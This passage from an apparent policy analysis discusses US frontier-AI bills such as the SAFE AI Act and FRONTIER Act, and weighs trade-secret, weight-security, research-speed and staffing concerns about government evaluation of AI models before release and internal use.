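The drawback of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. The standards would therefore have to suit models very different from those Congress had in mind when it passed the law.

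It is unclear how much of this can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. The original FRONTIER Act followed in July and aimed for uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

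Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft.

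### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers worry that evaluators could reveal trade secrets, such as training methods that would be very valuable to competitors. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November assessment for this reason. But regulators can review confidential information without publishing it. Under the Code, the AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them, while the public gets at most a summary that omits sensitive commercial details. External evaluators must agree to protect confidential information. These rules answer most of the objection to inspection, though the public still has to trust people who have seen evidence it hasn't seen.

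Security is a more difficult problem because each person given access is another possible route for a thief or spy. The most useful version for testing may be the most dangerous if stolen, since it has the fewest safeguards. METR acknowledged that transparency sometimes reduces security, and that keeping a model secret gives some protection. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, so the weights never leave its computers. The Code allows this arrangement for access after release and requires evaluators to have suitable security procedures. A government that placed its own staff inside companies would also need to vet those staff as carefully as the companies vet employees who handle the weights.

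Testing models before internal use could also slow harmless or useful research, including safety work. Kwon and Casper warn that unclear boundaries might discourage beneficial experiments. Fully assessing every checkpoint would be excessive. The Code takes a more practical approach: developers run quick, often automated tests at set points, such as when more staff get access or the model gets new tools, and investigate further if the results are worrying. A law could require the same for internal models and reserve a full review for those that gain broad permissions or do a large share of the company's research.

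The direct cost of evaluators is probably small compared with what these companies spend on training models. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger constraint. Commenting on a proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a required test before release is only as effective as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models. It also notes that there are only about five frontier companies, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Even a team of 50, with ten resident evaluators at each of five companies, would be hard to recruit because the companies want the same people and can pay them more. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act is too long for the risks the act addresses, but the government would need some of that time to hire and train its evaluators.
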